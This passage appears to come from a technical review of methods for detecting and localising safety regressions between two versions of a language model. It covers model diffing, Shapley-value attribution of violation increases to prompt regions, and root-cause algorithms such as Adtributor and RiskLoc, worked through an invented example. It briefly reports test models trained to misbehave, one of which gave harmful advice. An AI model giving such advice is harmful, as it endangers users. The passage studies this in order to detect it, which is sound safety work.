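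The unlearning results suggest that the method rarely reports differences that don't exist. It confirmed none of the 135 hypotheses on Persona, but about 10 of 50 on BOLD, where the altered model left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors. None of those hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. A developer who had used only Persona would have seen no side effects.

The method can also miss small differences. Even with 400 scores per hypothesis, an AUC much below 0.6 may not pass the correction for multiple tests. The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the checker. Across the three prompt sets, an average of 29 hypotheses about knowledge editing passed with the researchers' usual checker, but only 14 passed with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5-nano.

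### Language models and sparse autoencoders

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of generating hypotheses from the two models' responses to the same 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat.

In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of responses and lists the differences. The program replaces the names of the two models with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same cluster, then embeds and clusters the differences. Gemini turns each cluster into one hypothesis. The program attributes the behaviour to the model that showed it in most of the cluster's differences, and discards the cluster if that model's share is below 65%.

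The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as table formatting. The autoencoder is built for a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which processes the responses of both compared models. The program counts how often each feature is active for each model's responses and selects the features with the largest differences, which Gemini then describes. Because the features come from Llama, this method, like the first, doesn't need the compared models' weights.

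To test a hypothesis h, a checker reads n = 500 new pairs of responses and decides which response shows the behaviour more strongly, if either does. If it picks the expected model r times and the other model w times, then

frequency(h) = (r + w)/n and accuracy(h) = r/(r + w).

The two methods had similar frequencies and accuracies overall, but the language-model method described behaviour more directly. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it found that one used more tables, while the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters. The researchers confirmed the difference by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of one version's responses and 13.9% of the other's.

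### Rare failures and the choice of prompts

Kempf and colleagues also tested a Qwen model that had learned to misbehave through training on risky financial advice. The language-model method produced the hypothesis that this model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Its true accuracy is uncertain, because a hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would get 17 out of 17 about one time in 20.

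A ranking by size would have buried the finding. An earlier way of scoring hypotheses subtracts the share of prompts on which the behaviour points to the wrong model from the share on which it points to the right one, which equals

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

The harmful-advice hypothesis scores 0.034, while the hypothesis that the altered model writes shorter responses scores 0.73, about 21 times as much. Automatic ratings of how interesting each hypothesis was did not reliably correct this ranking. Three language models gave the harmful-advice hypothesis an average of 2.67 out of 5, below the 3.33 they gave to one about made-up facts. An engineer looking for safety failures should therefore read the low-frequency hypotheses too.

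Rare failures would be even harder to find with Pope and colleagues' method. Suppose one of the contexts is self-harm role-play, where the violation rate rises from 2% to 6% in the invented example. The 20 responses from the new version would contain about one violation on average, and none 29% of the time. Even if GPT-5 noticed the violation and wrote the right hypothesis, a perfect checker would reach an AUC of only 0.52, because most responses from both versions would still be acceptable. The checker would need about 590 scores for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even before any correction for multiple tests. Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures because it looks at typical responses.

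The language-model method in Kempf and colleagues' comparison has an advantage here because it examines every pair of responses. If a difference appears on 3.4% of 1,000 prompts, the method has about 34 descriptions of it to cluster. However, it can only find differences that the prompts elicit.

In another test, the researchers compared a Gemma model with a version trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption, although the altered model showed it on questions such as what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to reveal it. The researchers collected 200 responses to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test on 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

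The prompts were therefore the main cause of the failure. For safety work, a developer needs prompts that give the model many opportunities to break its policy, because ordinary conversations contain few. Such prompts overstate how often users will see a violation, but they make a change easier to find. Kempf and colleagues say that nobody has tested these methods enough for a rigorous safety audit to rely on them alone.

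### Differences that are not regressions

A confirmed hypothesis shows only that two models behave differently. The new behaviour may be worse, better or just different in style. For example, after reasoning distillation, the Llama model rejected harmful and deceptive statements more consistently.

A difference that is easy to detect may also matter little. On statements about narcissism, the distilled model's tendency to agree barely changed, but the model had started to analyse the statements step by step, and the hypothesis reached an AUC of 0.90. On anti-LGBTQ statements, the probability of agreement fell by 32 percentage points, but the AUC was only 0.73. Across the Persona categories, the AUC was almost uncorrelated with the change in agreement. Kempf and colleagues similarly found mainly formatting differences when they searched for the words at which two Gemini versions' predictions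 diverged most.

Counting regressions requires knowing which behaviour is correct. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) establishes this for text classifiers by editing inputs in ways that have a known effect on the correct answer. For example, an extra space should leave the answer the same, while adding "not" may reverse it. The tool compares two versions of a classifier only on inputs that both classified correctly before the edit, so any new failure comes from the edit.

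Across three updates, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons. In one case, retraining raised the model's accuracy on the original inputs from 46% to 73%. But on the 7,513 inputs that both versions classified correctly, the share of answers that stayed correct with an extra space in the input fell from 69% to 45%.

A safety engineer could do something similar by taking harmful requests that both versions refuse, rewriting them as role-play, and counting those that only the new version then answers. This would miss requests that the new version already answers in their plain form, and it would test only the rewrites the engineer had thought of.

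### Restricting the search to flips

To search for unknown safety regressions, a developer can use the judge's verdicts as the standard and look for patterns among the flips. This could work as follows:

1. Set some prompts aside as held-out prompts. Run both versions on the rest, and have the same judge label all the responses.
2. Collect the new violations and the fixed violations.
3. Show a language model prompts from both groups, without the responses, and ask which kinds of request are more common among the new violations.
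4. Find the held-out prompts that match each description, and compare the two versions' violation rates on all of them, including the prompts that did not flip.

The third step leaves out the responses because a region has to describe prompts, and a description such as "gives dangerous advice" describes only responses.

The developer compares new violations with fixed ones because verdicts on risky prompts flip in both directions. In the invented example, role-play makes up 25% of all prompts, 79% of the new violations and 44% of the fixed ones. If the developer compared the new violations with all prompts, role-play would stand out even if the update had changed no violation rates, because its verdicts flip more often. If an update raised the number of new violations by the same factor everywhere, the new and fixed violations would contain the same mixture of prompts and differ only in number.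 The search would then find no pattern, and the developer would have to conclude that the regression was general.

Selecting flips also gives the language model many violations instead of one or none. Collecting enough flips is difficult. At the flip rate in the invented example, 1,000 prompts would produce only about 22 flips, of which 16 or 17 would be new violations. Many of these would be due to chance or judge errors. The developer would need many more prompts or a set chosen to be risky.

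Neither Pope and colleagues nor Kempf and colleagues restrict their searches to changes in a safety verdict. Eyuboglu and colleagues come closest, since they search for changes in error. If a violation counted as an error, their score would become the +1, 0 and −1 scale with the signs reversed. They tested their method on image tags and answers to questions, where errors are much more common than safety violations usually are.

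## Dividing a measured increase among regions

In the invented example, the update added 110 violations, and the rise was clear in two of the six regions. To decide where repair would help most, the developer has to divide the 110 among the regions.

### When the prompts stay the same

If both versions answer the same prompts and the regions cover them all without overlapping, the contributions add up to the increase. Each contribution equals the region's size multiplied by the change in its violation rate. For region R with n(R) prompts, an old rate r₀(R) and a new rate r₁(R),

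c(R) = n(R) × [r₁(R) − r₀(R)].

| Region | Share of prompts | Change in rate (points) | Contribution | Share of the increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm, direct | 20% | +0.1 | +2 | 1.8% |
| Self-harm, role-play | 10% | +4.0 | +40 | 36.4% |
| Chemistry, direct | 25% | 0.0 | −1 | −0.9% |
| Chemistry, role-play | 5% | +1.0 | +5 | 4.5% |
| Harassment, direct | 30% | +0.1 | +3 | 2.7% |
| Harassment, role-play | 10% | +6.1 | +61 | 55.5% |
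| All prompts | 100% | +1.1 | +110 | 100% |

The rate for chemistry role-play rose ten times as much as the rate for direct harassment, but their contributions are similar because direct harassment has six times as many prompts. A small region can contribute little even if its rate rises by a large factor. If violations in a region of 100 prompts went from 1 to 6, its rate would be six times as high, but it would contribute only 5 violations to the increase. Harassment role-play contributed 61, though its rate only tripled.

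Contributions therefore depend on how many prompts of each kind the developer chose to test. A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts per category shows where violations occur on the benchmark, which may not be where users encounter them. To estimate where users encounter them, the developer can replace n(R) with the number of prompts from R in real traffic. Violations are also weighted equally, regardless of how serious they are. If the developer considered a chemistry violation ten times as harmful as the others, chemistry role-play's share would rise from 4.5% to 34%, although its increase could still be due to chance.

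### Shares above 100%

Suppose the update had also reduced violations in direct harassment from 60 to 3. That region would contribute −57, and the total increase would be only 50. Harassment role-play would still add 61 violations, which would be 122% of the increase, and self-harm role-play would account for another 80%. The shares of all regions would still add up to 100%, because direct harassment's share would be −114%.

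As the total increase approaches zero, the shares become very large, and at zero they are undefined. An update with little or no total increase may still need repair, so reporting the number of violations along with the shares is safer.

Dividing by the sum of the positive contributions alone would keep every positive share below 100%, but that sum depends on how the developer draws the regions. In the original example, it is 111 with the six regions above. If every prompt were its own region, it would be 165, the number of new violations, but the net increase would still be 110.

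### When the mix of prompts changes

A developer who compares deployment logs from before and after an update has another problem, because users may also have changed what they ask. Suppose that role-play grew from 25% to 35% of traffic. Its violation rate rose from 2.6% to 6.84%, as in the example, and the rate for direct prompts rose from 1.40% to 1.45%. The overall rate then rose by 1.64 percentage points, from 1.70% to 3.34%. These are the overall rates for every combination of old and new:

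| Mix of prompts | Old rates | New rates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old mix, 25% role-play | 1.70% | 2.80% |
| New mix, 35% role-play | 1.82% | 3.34% |

If the developer changes the mix first and then the rates, the mix accounts for 0.12 points and the rates for 1.52. If the rates change first, they account for 1.10 points and the mix for 0.54.

The answers differ because extra role-play traffic adds more violations once role-play has become riskier. Replacing a direct prompt with a role-play prompt raises the chance of a violation by 1.2 points under the old rates and 5.4 points under the new ones. About 0.42 points of the increase exist only because both the traffic mix and the violation rates changed, and each order assigns all of that to whichever factor changes last.

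For some decisions, one order is clearly right. If users had not changed their habits, the rate would have risen by 1.10 points. Going back to the old version now would lower the rate by 1.52 points, because the new mix of prompts would remain.

A mix shift can also hide an improvement. If role-play grew to half of all traffic while its failure rate fell to 2.5% and the rate for direct prompts fell to 1.35%, the overall rate would rise from 1.70% to 1.93%, even though both regions had become safer.

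### The Shapley value

When no particular order fits the question, the Shapley value offers a compromise by averaging over all of them. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. Here the players are the factors that changed, and v(S) is the change in the overall rate when only the factors in the set S take their new values. With n factors, the value of factor i is

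φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the amount that factor i adds when it changes after the factors in S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those factors come before it.

Two factors can be ordered in only two ways, so the mix's share is the average of 0.12 and 0.54, or 0.33 points, and the rates' share is the average of 1.52 and 1.10, or 1.31 points.

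The Shapley value is the only rule with all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total change.
- Null player: a factor that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Symmetry: two factors that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Linearity: if the total is the sum of two measures, such as violations in English and in French, a factor's value is the sum of its values for each measure.

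The number of sets doubles with each added factor, so 20 factors have about a million. For regions that don't overlap, there is a shortcut. If the whole mix is one factor and each region's rate is another, then

- the value of a region's rate is the average of its old and new shares of traffic, multiplied by the change in its rate;
- the value of the mix is the sum, over all regions, of the average of the old and new rates multiplied by the change in share.

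In the example, the Shapley value for role-play's rate is 0.30 × 4.24, or 1.27 points. The values for the direct-prompt rate and the mix are 0.04 and 0.33 points. If the mix stays the same, a region's value is its contribution c(R) divided by the total number of prompts, so the Shapley value gives the same split as dividing the 110 directly.

The Shapley value is more useful when regions overlap. Suppose the regions are "role-play" and the three topics, harassment, self-harm and chemistry, so every role-play prompt belongs to two regions. If v(S) counts the net new violations on prompts in at least one region of S, the Shapley value divides each flip equally among the regions that contain it. Role-play gets 53 violations, harassment 33.5, self-harm 22 and chemistry 1.5, which add up to 110.

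However, this result depends on which regions are on the list. If the developer adds a "fiction" region containing exactly the same prompts as role-play, role-play's Shapley value drops from 53 to 35. An engineer who saw only that figure would underestimate the problem, so a low value is not a good reason to ignore a region that overlaps others.

### Attributing a change to the data

Machine learning researchers have mostly used Shapley values to divide a single prediction among the model's input features. Some have applied them to a problem closer to this one, in which an unchanged model performs worse on new data. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 method that divided a change in performance among individual variables. The method treated each variable's distribution separately and worked only for categorical variables.

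The paper's own method uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Each factor is the distribution of one variable given its causes, such as patients' vital signs given their age. To estimate the effect of changing only some factors, the method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new data in those respects. This requires the old data to include some examples of every kind of case in the new data. The user must also know the causal graph and have measured every variable in it.

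The graph is necessary because data alone cannot always determine the attribution. In one of the researchers' examples, a model predicts Y from X, and its error grows when both variables shift. The shift began with whichever variable causes the other, but the error grows by the same amount either way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, images and hospital records. In one test, they removed some older patients from a dataset of intensive-care patients in the American Midwest and trained a model on the rest. The model predicted deaths less accurately in the South, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Retraining the model with more older patients shrank the gap between the two areas by 36.6%. The attribution therefore pointed to a useful fix, although the researchers had caused part of the gap by removing older patients.

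*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no causal graph. The user divides the variables into baseline ones, such as age and sex, and others, such as diagnoses. The method then replaces the old data with the new in a fixed order, starting with the baseline variables, then the other variables, and finally the relationship between all the variables and the outcome. In the invented logs, this would mean changing the mix before the rates, so the method would attribute 0.12 points to the mix. For the last two steps, the method also uses Shapley values to estimate how much each non-baseline variable helps explain the changes in performance, and it gives confidence intervals for these estimates.

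Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulations and two real datasets. A model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital was 70% accurate on patients in general but 53% accurate on those with heart failure, mainly because the two groups had different characteristics (a change in mix). A model that predicts whether people have public health insurance had a similar drop, from 84% accuracy in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, but mainly because people with the same characteristics had different chances of being insured (a change in rates). Income was the most important variable in the insurance case.

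### Dividing a mix shift

The regions' shares have to add up to 100%, so role-play cannot grow unless something else shrinks. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the 0.33 points due to the change in mix in the invented logs between the growth of role-play and the decline of direct prompts. With three or more regions, the effect of growth in one depends on which of the others shrink.

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) shows that treating each group's share of the data as a separate factor can give absurd results. In one example, whenever one group's share was changed, the other shares were rescaled to keep the total at 100%. One group received a positive Shapley value even though it made up 25% of the data both before and after the shift.

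SHAPSHIFT avoids this by using the branches of a decision tree. If a tree divides prompts by framing and then by topic, one factor is role-play's share of all prompts, another is self-harm's share of role-play prompts, and so on. Each can change while the others stay the same. The result still depends on the tree, since dividing by topic first would produce different factors.

The program explains changes in a model's average prediction, such as the share of loan applications it would approve. If the model combines many decision trees, the program uses the tree that best explains the change. For other models, such as neural networks, it builds a tree to stand in for the model. Any change in the average prediction within the tree's final groups counts as unexplained. Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 shifts between states and years in US Census data. With trees of eight final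 groups, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% of the change for every type of model.

When a safety regression is measured by giving both versions the same prompts, no region's share of the prompts changes, so SHAPSHIFT would report the whole increase as unexplained. It also builds its stand-in trees to keep changes within the final groups small, whereas a search for regressions needs groups in which the violation rate changed a lot. Bewley and colleagues suggest giving each final group its own Shapley value for the change inside it, which would show where the violation rate rose, but they have not pursued this because of the computation required. They tested the method only on tabular data, so a developer would first have to tag each prompt with features such as topic, framing and language.

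### Separating the update from the users

These three methods estimate what would have happened under unobserved combinations of conditions. A developer who still has the old version can measure those combinations directly by running prompts from both periods on both versions with the same judge. This gives all four overall rates in the earlier table.

Running the later requests on the old version also reveals shifts in the mix of requests within a region. If users' role-play requests had become more extreme, the logged failure rate for role-play would rise and the update would look responsible. The old version's failure rate on those same requests would show how much of the rise came from the requests themselves.

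Long conversations are harder to rerun because users' later messages respond to the first version's replies. The update may also have caused part of the mix shift. For example, users may have sent more role-play requests because the new version complied with them more often. The Shapley value would still assign the effect of that growth to the mix.

### Locating a change takes more data than detecting it

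Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, used simulations to measure how often a program identifies exactly the categories that changed. Each trial compared two equal-sized samples from five categories, two of which had changed in frequency. The drift test sums one term per category, based on how far the category's counts are from those expected if nothing had changed. The program flagged every category whose term exceeded 40% of the total.

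| Size of each sample | Trials with exactly the right categories |
|---:|---:|
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 98% |

According to Ba, the test for drift already rejects decisively at a size of 500, though the paper gives no rejection rate for that size. Ba also reports an average of 2.4 named categories at 500 and 2.2 at 1,000. The stated rule could not have produced these averages, because at most two categories can each have more than 40% of a total. The simulation also concerned how often categories occur, rather than how often a model fails in them.

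The general conclusion still holds, as the invented example shows. Suppose the developer had run only 1,000 prompts, in the same proportions. A typical result would be 17 new violations and 6 fixed ones, enough to detect a rise (p = 0.03). Harassment role-play would have about 7 new and 1 fixed (p = 0.07), and self-harm role-play about 5 and 1 (p = 0.22). The developer would know that the model had become less safe, but no single region would show a significant rise.

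A developer can detect a rise if the combined evidence from all regions is strong enough, but locating it requires a correct decision about every region, so the chance of a mistake grows with the number of regions. If each decision had an independent 95% chance of being right, the developer would get all six regions right 74% of the time. With 45 categories, they would get them all right only 10% of the time.

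Ranking the regions takes more data again. For an 80% chance of success in the invented example, the developer would need roughly:

- 1,400 prompts to detect the overall rise;
- 4,100 prompts to detect the rise in self-harm role-play, after correcting for six tests;
- 23,000 prompts to show that harassment role-play contributed more than self-harm role-play.

Even the full 10,000 prompts are too few to settle whether harassment role-play contributed more to the increase than self-harm role-play. Its measured contribution was 21 violations larger, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 43. Harassment role-play's 55% share of the increase is also imprecise, with an interval of about 42% to 69%. Feng and colleagues had the same problem with their hospital data, where 3,750 patients from each group were too few to show which of the top two diagnoses mattered more.

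A developer who plans to repair both role-play regions does not need to know which one contributed more. The ranking matters when the developer has time to repair only one, or wants to choose a small set of regions that explains most of the increase.

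## Choosing the smallest set of regions that explains the increase

Once the developer knows each region's contribution, the next step is to choose a small explaining set to repair.

### The selection problem

Suppose there are m candidate regions, which may overlap. For a set S of them, let U(S) be all the prompts in at least one region of S. The set explains c(U(S)) violations, which is the number of new violations among those prompts minus the number of fixed ones. If C is the total increase and q is the share the developer wants to explain, the problem is to

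minimise cost(S), subject to c(U(S)) ≥ q × C.

In the invented example, C is 110, so a set must explain at least 99 violations to reach 90%.

The quantity to minimise could be the number of regions, the length of their descriptions or their coverage, but none of these works alone. Minimising the number of regions or the length of the descriptions can select "all prompts" again, because it is a single region with a very short description.

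Minimising coverage leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose the developer divides the 10,000 prompts into the 2,700 cells of topic, language and framing described earlier. The cells' contributions add up to 110, so the developer can always reach 99 by picking at most 99 cells that each gained violations. Those cells make up under 4% of the grid, but the list would mostly record where individual violations happened to fall. The developer needs to limit both the number of regions and their coverage.

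If the regions don't overlap and the aim is to use as few as possible, we can sort them by contribution and take them from the top until their total reaches the target. This works because no set of k regions has a larger total than the k largest. In the example, the top region explains 55% of the increase, the top two explain 92% and the top three explain 96%.

Ranking regions by contribution can fail when the goal is to cover as few prompts as possible. A region with 60 added violations among 5,000 prompts would rank above two regions that each have 35 among 500 prompts, although the two smaller regions together explain 70 with a fifth of the prompts. Finding the regions that reach a target number of added violations with the fewest prompts is a version of the knapsack problem. Because contributions are whole numbers, a program can solve it exactly by working out the fewest prompts needed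 to reach each total from 1 up to the target.

### When regions overlap

Choosing the fewest regions is much harder when regions overlap, because the problem then includes set cover as a special case. Set cover is the problem of finding the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. The two problems are identical if every item is a new violation, no violations are fixed and the target is 100%. No known algorithm solves every case of set cover quickly.

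A greedy algorithm gives an approximate answer. At each step, it adds the region that explains the most violations not already counted, and it stops when it reaches the target. If no prompt has a negative weight, two guarantees hold:

- With k regions, the greedy set explains at least 63% of what the best k regions would.
- If the best set needs k regions to explain T violations, the greedy set needs at most k × ln T, rounded up, for any T above 1. For a target of 99, that is about 4.6 times as many.

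The second guarantee holds because the k best regions together contain enough violations to make up any remaining shortfall, so one of them must make up at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step shrinks the shortfall by at least that fraction.

Fixed violations invalidate this argument because they have negative weight. Suppose region A has 10 new violations and 12 fixed ones, and region B has 10 other new violations and the same 12 fixed ones. Each region alone contributes −2, so the greedy algorithm would reject both, even though together they contribute 20 − 12 = +8.

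Counting only new violations would restore the guarantee, but it would also count random flips as part of the problem. With the six basic regions, any set that includes 90% of the example's 165 new violations covers at least 75% of the prompts, because 35 of the new violations were on direct prompts, where 31 earlier violations disappeared.

An exhaustive search is often more practical, because a long list of regions would be of little use and only small sets need to be checked. Three hundred candidates form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, which a computer can check one by one. With thousands of candidates, the developer can first discard those that are too small or show no clear rise.

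Another option is to allow only regions that don't overlap. *Hierarchical Summarization of Metric Changes* (2017) describes applications of the Cascading Analysts algorithm, which Google Analytics has used. The algorithm imitates an analyst who repeatedly divides the data by one attribute and picks out interesting parts. It uses dynamic programming to choose the divisions and parts with the highest total score, up to a set number of parts. *TSEXPLAIN* (2022) applies the algorithm to changes over time and returns at most three parts by default.

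The simplest score is the size of the change in each part. But if nearly every part rises, the whole dataset scores at least as well as any selection of parts, so the algorithm may return the whole dataset. *Hierarchical Summarization of Metric Changes* avoids this by scoring the change in each part's share of the total. In the invented example, role-play's share of all violations rises from 38% to 61%, while harassment's share rises only from 53% to 55%.

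### Why the share of the increase cannot settle the choice

Several sets reach the 90% target in the invented example:

| Set | Regions | Coverage | Violations explained | Share of the increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play | 1 | 25% | 106 | 96% |
| Harassment role-play and self-harm role-play | 2 | 20% | 101 | 92% |
| Harassment and self-harm | 2 | 70% | 106 | 96% |
| All prompts | 1 | 100% | 110 | 100% |

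Role-play and the two whole topics explain the same number of violations. To choose between them, the developer can look at the prompts that belong to only one of them. If the update had made the model worse at handling harassment and self-harm in general, the violation rate on direct requests about those topics should have risen too. Those 5,000 direct prompts had 27 new violations and 22 fixed ones, a rise of 0.1 percentage points (p = 0.57). The rate on role-play prompts about the same topics rose by 5.1 points. The topics therefore explain the increase only because they contain the role-play prompts.

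Whether to choose all of role-play or only its two worst topics depends on chemistry role-play. The measured rise there was clearly smaller than in the other two topics and may be due to chance, but the true change could still be a harmful increase. If chemistry violations are dangerous, including those 500 prompts in the repair is a precaution that takes little extra work.

The threshold also affects which descriptions qualify. Both qualify at 90%, but at 95% the set must explain at least 105 violations, so the two role-play topics no longer suffice.

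### Adtributor: one attribute at a time

Engineers who run large online services face a similar problem when a total such as revenue suddenly changes. They have an actual value and a forecast for each combination of attributes, such as data centre and device type. For a model update, the new version's violations would replace the actual values and the old version's would replace the forecasts.

*Adtributor* (Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool for Microsoft's advertising system. In one of its examples, revenue is forecast at $100 but comes in at $50. One data centre accounts for $47 of the drop, or 94%, but its share of revenue is still 94%, as forecast. Phones and tablets account for $49 of the drop, and their share of revenue falls from a forecast 50% to 2%. The devices are therefore a better clue to what went wrong, although the data centre is a shorter explanation.

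The tool measures this with a score called surprise. For a value with a forecast share p and an actual share q, the surprise is

½ × [p log₂(2p/(p + q)) + q log₂(2q/(p + q))],

which is zero if the share hasn't changed. Finding the best set can take exponential time, so Adtributor uses a greedy procedure:

1. For each attribute, sort the values by surprise.
2. Go down the list, keeping each value that accounts for more than 10% of the total change.
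3. Stop when the kept values explain more than 67% of the change.
4. Rank the resulting sets by total surprise and return the top three, at most one per attribute.

In the invented example, the framing attribute yields role-play, with a surprise of 0.019. The topic attribute yields self-harm and harassment, with a total surprise of 0.002. Both sets explain 96% of the increase, but Adtributor ranks role-play first because role-play's surprise is about eight times as high.

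Bhagwan and colleagues report an accuracy of over 95% on 128 alerts from two weeks of real data. The tool cannot report a combination such as "harassment role-play" unless someone adds it as a separate value. They accepted this limit because very few faults in a year of alerts involved several attributes together. Safety failures may be different, since a model may fail only when a particular topic and framing occur together.

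### Squeeze and its successor

Squeeze searches combinations of attributes. It assumes that a fault changes all the affected cells by the same proportion, which is called the ripple effect. For example, a fault that halves orders in Beijing should halve them for each internet provider there. Squeeze first clusters cells with similar proportional changes, then looks for a short description of each cluster.

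Small counts make this clustering unreliable. If a cell normally has five orders, a count of four or six may be due to chance, but the proportional change could put the cell in the wrong cluster. *Generic and Robust Root Cause Localization for Multi-Dimensional Data in Online Service Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a successor called PSqueeze. It models the random variation in each count with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur, and gives each cell a probability of belonging to each cluster.

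On simulated faults in page views, PSqueeze's F1 score was 2% higher than Squeeze's at the lowest noise level and 25% higher at the highest. However, the researchers did not apply the noise model to rates, because they had difficulty choosing a suitable distribution. A violation rate based on few violations needs a noise model. A developer could instead apply the noise model to the number of violations if both versions answer the same prompts.

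The ripple effect is also a strong assumption to make about safety failures. In the invented example, violations roughly tripled in harassment and self-harm role-play but rose by only a third in chemistry role-play. Squeeze might treat the two different increases as separate faults, even if one change to the model caused both.

### How RiskLoc searches and stops

Kalander (2022), in *RiskLoc*, replaces the clusters with a simpler division into normal and abnormal cells. The program works as follows:

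1. Give each cell a deviation score, d = 2(f − v)/(f + v), where f is the forecast and v is the actual value. The score lies between −2 and 2, and is negative for a rise.
2. Find the cut-off between normal and abnormal cells. The program assumes that normal scores spread evenly around zero. After removing outliers, it takes the largest score in the direction opposite to the anomaly, and uses its mirror image as the cut-off.
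3. Weight the cells. An abnormal cell's weight is the size of its score, and a normal cell's weight is its distance from the cut-off. No weight can exceed 1.
4. Calculate a risk score for each region, which may combine many cells.
5. Check regions defined by one attribute, then by two, and so on. At the first level where any region has a risk of at least 0.5 and a large enough contribution, select the one that contributes most.
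6. Remove that region's cells and repeat the search.

The risk score is r₁ − r₂. If A is the total weight of the region's abnormal cells and B is that of its normal cells,

r₁ = A/(A + B + 1).

The other term, r₂, measures how far the cells depart from a uniform proportional change. It is zero if every cell in the region changed by the same factor.

The program stops when the remaining abnormal cells contribute less than 2% of what all the abnormal cells contributed at the start, or when no region qualifies. Each selected region must also contribute at least that much. The program doesn't have to explain a set share of the increase, such as 90%, so it can stop with much of the increase unexplained.

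This happens easily in the invented example. Six cells are too few for removing outliers, so suppose the program skips that part. Role-play has an r₁ of 0.70 and an r₂ of 0.40, because chemistry rose much less than the other topics. Its risk is 0.29, so the program rejects it, goes on to the individual cells, and selects harassment role-play and self-harm role-play. Together, these two cells explain 92% of the increase.

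Both cells have a risk of exactly 0.5. A single cell can never score higher, and when counts rise, it reaches 0.5 only if its count at least triples. If self-harm role-play had ended with 59 violations instead of 60, the program would have returned only harassment role-play, which explains 55% of the increase. With a risk threshold of 0.4, the count would only have to double. Kalander found that thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 gave fairly similar accuracy on six datasets, but those datasets contained thousands of cells.

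### Accuracy on simulated and real faults

Kalander compared RiskLoc with five earlier methods. Besides Adtributor and Squeeze, these were R-Adtributor, which runs Adtributor repeatedly on smaller parts of the data; HotSpot, which uses Monte Carlo tree search; and AutoRoot, a revised version of Squeeze. The F1 scores on the four hardest datasets were:

| Method | Shopping data with complex faults | Faults with up to nine regions | Faults in single cells | Grid of 24 million cells |
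|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adtributor | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| R-Adtributor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| HotSpot | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Squeeze | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| AutoRoot | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| RiskLoc | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

RiskLoc did much better on easier data, with scores from 0.77 to 0.98. The scoring is strict, since a method gets no credit for naming a region slightly broader than the true one. But all the faults were simulated, and Kalander generated three of the four datasets in the table. The simulated faults in the shopping data followed the ripple effect, which RiskLoc's risk score also assumes.

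Real faults can be much harder to locate than simulated ones. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, tested five methods, not including RiskLoc, on 135 real incidents at an online video service. Experienced operators had established the causes. The methods analyzed the share of viewers whose video stalled, which is a rate like the violation rate. Squeeze scored 0.04, compared with 0.88 in Li and colleagues' earlier tests on a simulated success rate. HotSpot also scored 0.04, R-Adtributor 0.10, AutoRoot 0.26 and RobustSpot 0.40. RobustSpot's developers had introduced the dataset, which may have helped it.

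Zhou and colleagues then replaced each method's way of calculating contributions with Shapley values. This raised the best score to 0.51, achieved by AutoRoot. A developer who runs the same prompts on both versions already has exact contributions, so they would not get this improvement. The remaining errors show that choosing the right regions is difficult even with better contributions.

Some newer tools don't search for combinations of attributes. *KPIRoot+* (2025) traces a fault in a cloud system to related performance measures, and its developers consider that specific enough for troubleshooting. The equivalent in a safety evaluation would be naming a category without looking for a narrower region inside it.

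### What changes when violations are rare

These methods suit services that record many events. When violations are rare, proportional changes become extreme. A cell that goes from no violations to one has a deviation score of −2, the same as one that goes from none to fifty. RiskLoc's minimum contribution removes many of the smallest cells, but it does not test whether a rise is larger than chance would produce.

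The old version's result is noisy too. If a cell averages five violations over many samples, a single sample will typically differ from that average by about two violations, or 45%. In Kalander's test data, the noise in the normal cells averaged at most about 20%.

A method for safety violations should therefore use the number of flips as well as the size of the change. One reasonable procedure is to:

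1. Merge cells until each has enough prompts to detect a rise that matters.
2. Keep the regions whose rise remains clear after correcting for the number of tests.
3. Search for the smallest set among them.
4. Measure the share that the set explains on held-out prompts.

The last step is necessary because the search tends to select regions that look bad by chance. The second step can exclude a small region with a severe failure. Any region where even one violation would be dangerous belongs on a separate list for human review, however little it contributes to the increase.

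### Three meanings of "explain"

The statement "role-play explains 96% of the increase" describes an arithmetic share, 106 violations out of 110.

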